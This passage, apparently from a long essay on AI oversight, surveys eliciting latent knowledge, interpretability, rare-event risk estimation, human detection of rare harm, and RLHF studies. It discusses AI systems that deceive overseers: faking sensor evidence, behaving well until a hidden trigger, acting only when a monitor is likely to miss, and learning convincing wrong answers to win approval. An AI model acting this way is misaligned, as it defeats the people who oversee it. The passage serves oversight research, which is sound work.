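For many plans, the larger problem is that p may be zero. An overseer who checks a plagiarised essay against the right book will recognise the copying, but the cooling operator could inspect a random 0.1% of her system's calculations every day and never recognise the one that predicts the algal bloom. If she would miss the harm even when looking at that calculation, no penalty, however large, can deter it.

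### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, made this problem more precise. It begins with an AI model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm then looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions may interfere with the cameras. The model's predictions take the interference into account, so the model in some sense "knows" about it, but the predicted video looks fine. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the task of training the model to report what it knows.

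In ARC's main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. People add a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on cases where they think they know the answer. They want a *direct translator*, which reports what the system knows about the diamond. But they may get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching video of the vault would believe and reports that.

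| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | Gone | Present | Present |

In the simple cases, both reporters answer every question correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. Including the faked video in the training data makes things worse, because the person labels the diamond "present" and training then penalises the direct translator for answering correctly.

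Christiano and his co-authors test possible solutions in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a case where it fails. The builder might ask a skilled person to stage fake videos and label them correctly. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to simulate a cleverer person, who would spot those fakes but miss the ones a superintelligent system would invent. The builder might instead penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that simulating a person is complicated. But the model may represent the vault as billions of particles, and finding the diamond among them could be even more complicated.

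In early 2022 ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) if they could handle every counterexample it had described. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the problem unsolved in the worst case and says that such cases may or may not come up in practice. ARC also suspected that better data wouldn't be enough and that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure.

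*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a mathematical paper, partly supports that suspicion. It proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent will report what the evaluator would conclude instead of what is true. If she makes no mistakes in training but would make them in some other situation, there is still a risk that the agent has learned to predict her verdict. The theorem does not establish how large that risk is.

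*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by telling a model during training how good its current oversight is, so that people can then ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The hope is that the model already has some idea of what such an evaluator would conclude. But nobody can supply examples of ideal oversight for questions that people can't answer, so the method depends on the model extrapolating as intended.

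### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They have shown that these can contain a correct answer when the model's output is wrong. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" language models in which a simple statistical probe recovered the right answers from the activations. Other researchers have trained decoders that answer questions about activations in plain language. *Split Personality Training* instead trains an additional personality within the model, which can use the model's internal states when it reports on them.

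*MechELK* (2026) claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output is wrong or evasive. It locates the parts of a network that seem to carry the knowledge, then intervenes on them to test whether they do. This is encouraging, but researchers can count successes only where they already know the right answer. An overseer who needs the method to tell her something new can't check its results this way, and 78.3% isn't high enough for her to treat a failure to find latent knowledge as evidence of safety.

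*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) created a fairer test by training models to use information that they denied having. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using various tools. In every setting, the most effective technique was to supply the first few words of an answer and let the model continue, which often led it to reveal what it knew. This technique did not involve examining the model's internals.

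Success at extracting secrets that are easy to put into words, such as a user's gender, is only modest evidence that the same tools would work on ARC's hard cases, which concern facts that people would struggle to understand even with help.

Even accurate tools for reading activations can't answer every question. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies what a monitor could learn from these tools that isn't in a conversation's transcript. A monitor that sees only activations may do worse than one that reads the transcript, because the activations needn't preserve every detail of the input. Adding activations to the transcript can help only with claims about how the model processed the conversation. In the cooling example, the transcript would show whether anybody mentioned the river, while activations might show whether the system used a prediction of the river's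 temperature to choose the pump settings. The paper's method for deciding which explanations are true relies on an assumption, which the paper says leaves the ELK problem "sidestepped rather than solved".

ARC is now working on more basic questions. One of its researchers, giving a personal view of ARC's plans, describes trying to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure instead of from samples of its output. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with each input. If a network could end up like that, inspecting it after training would be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch its structure form during training. The group also hoped to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, for example because a video was faked. That work is mostly on hold because nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical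 conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back to run the group in 2026, calls its programme an ambitious bet.

### How much is enough?

An overseer doesn't have to understand everything about how a system works. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose the operator uses it to relate the building's electricity use to the outdoor temperature. The computer finds the best line far more easily than she could by hand, perhaps with an algorithm she doesn't know. But the result probably contains no knowledge she lacks, because she can see the slope and understand what it implies.

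The overseer needs access to the facts that the system is using, but "using" and "knowing" are hard to define for a computer program. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* considers several ways to attribute beliefs to a program. If a program outputs 1 for some number but would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, we can reasonably say that it knows the number is prime. If a chess program gives up a piece to gain time, its moves may imply a belief about how much time is worth. The essay doesn't choose between these methods, because a sufficiently informed overseer's judgments should be at least as good as the beliefs that any reasonable method would attribute to the system.

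It also proposes a way to compare two sets of beliefs. Suppose a third person learns that the operator puts the chance of a leak at p, and that the system puts it at q. In simplified form, the operator is well enough informed if the third person would still accept her estimate:

expected chance of a leak, given p and q = p

If the operator's estimate is 1% and the system's is 80%, most people would raise their own well above 1%, so she fails the test. She would pass if she could show that the 80% came from a broken sensor. The result depends on whom the third person trusts, which Christiano regards as a weakness of the definition. A fully informed overseer would also have to meet this standard on every question, including ones nobody has thought to ask. One proposal is to give the job to supervisor models that share the planner's knowledge.

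The standard can be hard to meet even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. The simulation may determine whether Alice is angry with Bob, but someone reading a list of atomic positions would have to work out which atoms make up Alice and infer her mood from their motion.

An overseer could know everything a system knows and still not know everything it will do. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number, and then turn harmful. If that response is built into the network but the model has never considered it, the model may have no current belief about it for the overseer to discover. To find the response, the overseer would have to study how the model would behave on inputs it hasn't yet received.

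### Harm that the system never considered

John Wentworth argues in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) that reading an AI's thoughts would miss much of the danger, because a system can do great harm without intending it or thinking about the people it affects. For example, reading every thought of the engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators would have turned up nothing about the ozone layer.

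Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, replied that this is unlikely when the harm consists of an AI gaining a lot of power. People will be looking for signs of that, so if they miss them, the most obvious explanation is that the AI worked out how to avoid notice. He allowed that a powerful enough system could ignore people altogether, as someone building a house can ignore the ants on the site. Wentworth thinks a system could do this without an enormous advantage. In a political dispute with less capable opponents, he said, he would find the one or two officials who mattered and persuade them, and he could ignore any protest his opponents organised.

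Rohin Shah answered that an AI running on computers that people control would have to avoid many easy plans, such as openly asking for more resources, because these would reveal its goals. It would avoid them either by thinking about being caught or through habits learned in training, and an overseer might notice those habits forming.

This reply seems fairly strong for attempts to take power while people are watching. It is much weaker for side effects that no one is watching for. The cooling system can warm the river without deceiving the operator if the operator never checks the river.

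Shlegeris also suggested asking the system directly, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the outcome of its proposed action. Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to train an AI to answer such a question by searching its own knowledge, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). He agreed that people would use a good solution if someone found one. But he thinks they would still fail to ask about effects they would never notice, and that they couldn't safely let the system choose the questions because they couldn't judge its choices.

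Leo Gao, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that a solution to ELK would reveal only the side effects the system foresees. He thinks some unforeseen harm would occur even if a perfectly aligned AI tried its hardest to prevent it.

One commenter, Donald Hobson, expected a superhuman AI to track all its important consequences, including any that threatened humanity. Wentworth replied with the phrase "lazy data structures", a programming term for structures whose contents a computer works out only when needed. A cooling system with accurate data on the pipes may never calculate when they will leak if the answer doesn't affect its score.

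Gao's comment also implies that better oversight could make this worse. If people reject every plan that the system predicts will be harmful, a system that optimises for approval has an incentive to find plans whose harm it can't predict. It could do this without lying, by favouring plans it has analysed less thoroughly. The operator could require a corrosion forecast for every plan, but only if she had already identified corrosion as a possible risk.

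## What can a safe record or a low risk estimate say about a rare disaster?

An overseer who can't name the harm a plan might do can still look at how earlier plans turned out, or at an expert's estimate of the risk. Both are evidence, but they show less about rare harm than they seem to. This is true even if the cooling system has proposed 300 plans without a disaster and an expert calculates the risk at one in a billion.

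### The rule of three

Suppose each plan has the same probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that n plans in a row cause none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that reasonably fits a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, which means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of records of this length would be clean.

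So 300 safe plans put the upper bound on the disaster rate at 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million safe plans, or more than 8,000 years of approving one a day. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the record can't show that. A system that causes a disaster once in 10,000 plans has a 97% chance of completing 300 safely, so its record will usually look the same as one from a system that never fails.

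Engineers ran into this problem with critical software. Some specifications required a system to fail less than once in a billion hours. To support that claim by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which grew out of such requirements, concludes that people often demand more reliability from software than anyone can show it has. Two NASA researchers reached a similar conclusion that year, arguing that the amount of testing needed would be impractical whether testers check only a program's outputs or also model some of its internal structure. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively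 modest".

### When a safe plan isn't a completed trial

The rule of three assumes that every plan in the record has had time to fail. In the cooling example, the pipes start to leak in the sixth year, so a plan that began two years ago provides no evidence about leaks. This matters most when the use of a system is growing. If the number of approved plans doubles each year, only about one in 64 is more than six years old, or about five of 300 plans. The approximation is inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

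The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If the operator would detect only one harm in ten, the bound from 300 plans rises from 1% to 10%. Her record gives no bound on the risk from coolant that the contractor dumps where she can't look.

The trials are also not always independent. If all 300 plans ran at the same site during the same three mild summers, the overseer has 300 trials of the plans' arithmetic but only three of the weather. Three summers without a disastrous heatwave give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 63% on the yearly chance of one.

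A more capable optimiser creates a different problem, because it proposes plans unlike those in the record. In the earlier example of the selection effect, 0.1% of random plans were harmful, compared with 42% of the plans that a very wide search put forward. An operator who tried 300 of the random plans would have a 74% chance of finding no harmful ones, but the 1% bound from that record would not hold for the wider search. A more capable system might also be safer than its predecessor, but the operator can't learn that from the predecessor's plans.

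### When the calculation is wrong

Since records can't support very low risks, people calculate them instead. The difficulty with this, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), is that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound. For example, an expert might claim a risk of one in a billion, while the operator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The first term, for a sound argument, is about one in a billion. The second, for a flawed one, is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, so the total is also about one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure.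 If the expert refined the analysis and lowered the claim to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error destroyed a spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate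 of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete, since nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating.

The main example is particle colliders. Physicists put the chance that one collider would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was lower than the original, though it depended on further assumptions.

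A flawed argument could just as easily overstate a moderate risk as understate it, but almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, because nobody can prove it safe even to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities balance. Philosophers use the same cancelling argument about unforeseeable consequences, but it can fail for a plan that an optimiser selected because of its score.

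The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate. The value of 1 in 10,000 used above is a guess. If it were 1 in 10, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, and the operator has no data to choose between the two values. The formula is more useful for showing why she can't take a tiny risk estimate at face value than for producing a replacement.

A second, independent argument makes a low risk estimate much more reliable. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the extra risk from flawed arguments falls below the one in a billion originally claimed. But if the two arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, that assumption alone adds a risk of one in a hundred million. Two AI systems that learned from the same data may well share many assumptions,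 so their agreement may add less support than it appears to.

### Measuring rare behaviour without waiting for it

Researchers can run an AI model on the same input thousands of times, alter it and look inside it, options that the bomb's designers didn't have. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether such access could reveal behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Using very small models, they tried to estimate how often random text would lead a model to produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word). The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

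*Importance sampling* worked best. It searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them, but such inputs are sometimes practically impossible to find. The alternative is to measure the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to extreme cases. Wu and Hilton's main version treats two parts of that activity as independent, which lets it combine them in many more ways than were observed.

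Each assumption can fail. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while the extrapolation tended to overestimate them. Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if an event requires six successive steps that each happen one time in ten, its probability is one in a million, but each step is easy to observe. The method's estimates were less biased overall. However, it assumes that a fairly simple distribution describes the model's internal activity, and some estimates were much too low where that assumption failed. The older extrapolation did better when underestimates were treated as much worse than overestimates, which is how an overseer who fears a catastrophe would treat them.

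*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) later tested whole answers from larger models, using 313 harmful requests and five models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each request once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

To avoid needing so many samples, they altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, then gave its harmful answers less weight:

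weight of an answer = P(answer from the original) / P(answer from the unsafe version)

If 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version was 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them, the original's risk is (100/500)/2,000, or one in 10,000. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it works only if the unsafe version can produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the risk of another. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model by concentrating the sampling on partly written answers that seem more likely to turn out badly.

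These methods estimate a risk on inputs that researchers can specify. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast what will happen on many more inputs than they have tested. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries. They assume that if the highest probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, k shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

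| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.2 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.5 | about 1 in 3,000 |

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how a small test can warn of a danger that never appeared in it. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their forecasts of the worst query for misuse, 34% were too low. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that the ten most dangerous test queries already follow the pattern that holds for rarer, more dangerous ones. The first assumption fails if an attacker changes tactics, and the second fails if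 the trigger is something no test query resembles, such as the factors of one enormous number.

When the possible harm is severe, extrapolation has an advantage over importance sampling, which works by causing many failures during testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that causing these failures may itself be dangerous. Its method instead trains agents so that their behaviour on a few tasks makes it easier to forecast their worst behaviour on many.

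OpenAI has tested forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often the new replies contained misbehaviour and compared this with the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 instances of a kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. On average, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since its predecessor, though they did better where rates had changed substantially.

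Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. By the rule of three, finding no cases in about 100,000 conversations would support that figure as an upper limit. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes this difficulty in measuring very rare events and uses rare-event methods to estimate how often a model will consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

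That harm is convenient to study because a computer can measure it. For most other harms, a person or program has to recognise the harm. If a grader reads the cooling plan 10,000 times and never thinks of the river, all these methods will estimate the risk to the river as zero.

### Could any test be enough?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that safety testing can at best create an illusion of safety. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he imagines an AI system that might have learned either to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity on a particular date and then lie. Everything the system does before that date fits both rules, so no test can tell them apart in time. Arvan says that attempts to interpret a model's internal workings fail too, because researchers can study the model in only a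 tiny fraction of the situations it might meet.

One reply is that this is the general problem of induction. David Hume observed in the 18th century that past experience never logically guarantees the future. Nelson Goodman later invented the word "grue" for things that are green if people examine them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet people reasonably expect the next one to be green. If such alternatives made knowledge impossible, nobody could know that a bridge was safe either.

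This reply works against Arvan's strongest claim, because an alternative can fit all the evidence and still be very unlikely. Arvan says people would "probably" discover a misaligned system's aims too late. But he can't get that probability from the number of possible goals, since on his own account infinitely many good goals fit the evidence too.

Unlike an emerald, however, a system with aims that people would oppose may have a reason to behave well during tests. The odds formula for approval also applies to these tests. If honest and deceptive systems would both pass a test, a pass doesn't change the odds between them. An overseer who starts at 100 to 1 in favour of honesty will still be at 100 to 1 after a million such passes. The passes are evidence that the system isn't careless, because a careless system would have failed some of the tests.

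To shift those odds, she needs evidence that differs between the two cases. She could use tests that the system can't distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations in which models suspected a test about as often as in real ones, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Such tests help less if a system will act only once it has power that no realistic conversation offers. She could also inspect the system, because one that acts on the date must contain something that responds to the date, and she might find it before the date arrives. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to any input the system could meet, then estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour across it. Their experiments fall far short of this, because they dealt with single tokens from tiny models.

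Arvan's own solution is to treat AI systems as societies treat people, with police, armed forces and social practices that deter bad behaviour. But expecting deterrence to work also means predicting new behaviour from old. If people can learn nothing from tests about a system that has gained power, they can't learn anything about it from experience with deterrence either.

### Building a case from several parts

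A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer making one has to say how often something will go wrong, and the usual evaluations are poor evidence for this. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, report how a model handles prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these results with what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the evaluations predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time. Predictions from simulated conversations were right 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour.

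They propose that developers publish such forecasts in system cards before release and check them after. This would make safety claims testable, and people could use a developer's past errors to judge how much to trust its next forecast. But the evidence covers only part of what the models do, because the main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the company's coding agent, Codex. It also assessed each reply separately, so it could miss harm that builds up over a long plan or appears after the conversation ends.

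A developer can combine several claims to estimate the risk of harms much rarer than a simulation can detect. Suppose a disaster requires an agent to attempt something destructive and an automated monitor to miss the attempt. If the agent makes no attempt in 30,000 realistic tests, the rule of three bounds the rate of attempts at one in 10,000. If the monitor catches all of 300 staged attempts, it probably misses fewer than 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives one in a million, using about 30,000 trials instead of the three million needed to test for the disaster directly.

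The multiplication is valid only if the monitor misses real attempts no more often than staged ones. An agent that can tell when the monitor is likely to fail might act only then. If the monitor missed half of the real attempts, the bound would be one in 20,000, fifty times higher. That could happen even if both sets of tests had gone perfectly. The staged attempts also cover only what their designers thought of, and they leave out any harm that begins with a step neither the designers nor the monitor would recognise as destructive.

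## How well do people detect rare, delayed or disguised harm?

The value of an approval depends on how many harmful plans the overseer catches. Researchers can measure how well people detect problems in tasks with known answers, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray image or a bug in a short program. People do well on some of these tasks, but they do badly under conditions that are common in AI oversight.

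### When the target seldom appears

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which lists later studies that found the same pattern with road hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions.

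The total number of misses still fell, from 35 per thousand pictures to 3, so an overseer is better off with an AI system that seldom proposes anything harmful. But she can't assume she will catch as large a share of harmful proposals when they are rare as she did when they were common.

Part of the explanation may be that people who rarely find anything start to require more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), treats the effect as a shift of this kind. Haste may also contribute, since searchers who can correct their last answer can catch some of their mistakes. However, in a later study by Wolfe and others, neither forcing people to slow down nor having two people search together helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one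 of that study's remedies worked, which was to mix in bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done. This also produced more false alarms.

Slowing down may not help much if the searcher is thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search pictures for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of them, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

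Experts have the same problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary breast screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half of them were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in daily work but 12% in the session, according to a summary for health managers, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

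This is one small study, but it suggests that a company testing its overseers could easily overestimate how well they detect flaws. If half of the test plans contain a planted flaw, the overseers might catch 88% of the flaws in the test but only 70% of similar ones at work, where flaws are rarer.

Harm can also take many forms, each much rarer than harm as a whole. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

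Suppose an overseer does as well as those players and approves 95% of safe plans. If 1% of plans are harmful in familiar ways, the chance that a plan she approves is harmful is about 0.09%. If that 1% instead consists of dozens of different harms that each almost never occur, the chance is about 0.8%, only slightly below the original 1%. She would probably do worse than this, because the players had a list of what to look for, while the cooling operator has no list that includes an algal bloom.

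Organisations could try to keep overseers alert by mixing deliberately flawed plans in with the real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies a related idea in visual search, though it describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn.

### Learning that nothing goes wrong

People misjudge rare events even when they know the events are possible. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between learning about a risk from a description of the odds, such as a drug's package insert, and learning from one's own experience, which is usually all people have when deciding whether to back up a hard drive. People tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience.

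Suppose people choose repeatedly between losing £1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing £20. The average loss is the same. In experiments with these odds, people at first prefer the certain loss, but switch to the gamble after seeing the results of a few rounds. The gamble has a 77% chance of producing no loss in five rounds.

That suggests a simple explanation, which Fox and Hadar proposed in 2006. People who take small samples often don't see the rare event at all, so they may be reasoning sensibly from poor data. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. If sampling error were the whole explanation, an overseer could correct her judgment by studying a longer record. But if people also underweight rare events they have seen, she may not worry enough even when the record includes the disaster.

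Someone who approves dozens of an AI agent's requests a day learns from experience that approving is fine, because nearly every request seems to turn out well. Showing her the odds of a disaster beside each request could counteract this, but only if someone knows the odds, and it might make her refuse too many requests.

People learn even less from experience when harm is delayed. If pipes start to leak six years after a change in water chemistry, the operator may approve the same change at 20 other sites before she sees the first leak, and she might then blame the pipe supplier instead of the change.

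### When there is too much to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens to human review when AI greatly increases the amount of work. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do.

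| Share of code changes that received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The record doesn't show whether an approval without comment followed a careful reading. The company's count of accepted changes didn't show any of this either, which is a common problem with measures that become targets.

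This caused no obvious disaster at the company. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was added to the code, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Two weeks is also far too short to detect delayed harm like the corroding pipes.

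Reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable changes and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance, so they weren't especially careless with them either. But they didn't have time to review everything this carefully. An approval at this company was probably weaker evidence in 2026 than in 2024, even from the same reviewer.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand proposed changes or guide their reviews, so human review without AI may already be unusual in software.

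### Answers trained to win approval

The reviewers at that company had too much work to review, but as far as anyone knows that work wasn't misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns to produce answers that people will approve. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of training language models. Usually, a program learns to imitate people's ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the program rates highly.

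In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

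RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. The ratings for the reading task came from two sources, one specific to the task and the other a public website where users compare chatbots.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
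| Reading, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. Even if an evaluator had approved every correct program, their approval would have reduced the odds that a program was wrong by a factor of only 2.1 after RLHF, compared with 3.4 before it.

The evaluators worked as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. But the trained models' wrong answers came with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

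These results now look less general than they did in 2024. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The program that rated the answers never received the passage. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and got no extra reward for giving it, learning to sound convincing was almost the only way it could improve its score.

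The researchers repeated the training on one version of the reading task, this time with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and there was no sign of the model scoring higher while its answers got worse. With the shortened passages and the newer model, the model learned little but didn't get worse. So the original result seems fragile.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who said that many companies also shorten inputs to save computing power. They had withheld the passage from the rating program to imitate human raters, who can't check a long article for every answer.

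Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. They would be somewhat surprised if shortened inputs explained most of the programming result, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback. The dispute is mainly about how often normal training produces misleading models, and it doesn't weaken the evidence that people can get much worse at judging answers when a model has learned to sound right.

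The disputed setup also resembles a situation that matters here, in which the operator rates cooling plans without being able to see their effect on the river. Her ratings can then reward plans for sounding as if they protect the river, but not for protecting it.

### A plan that comes with an argument

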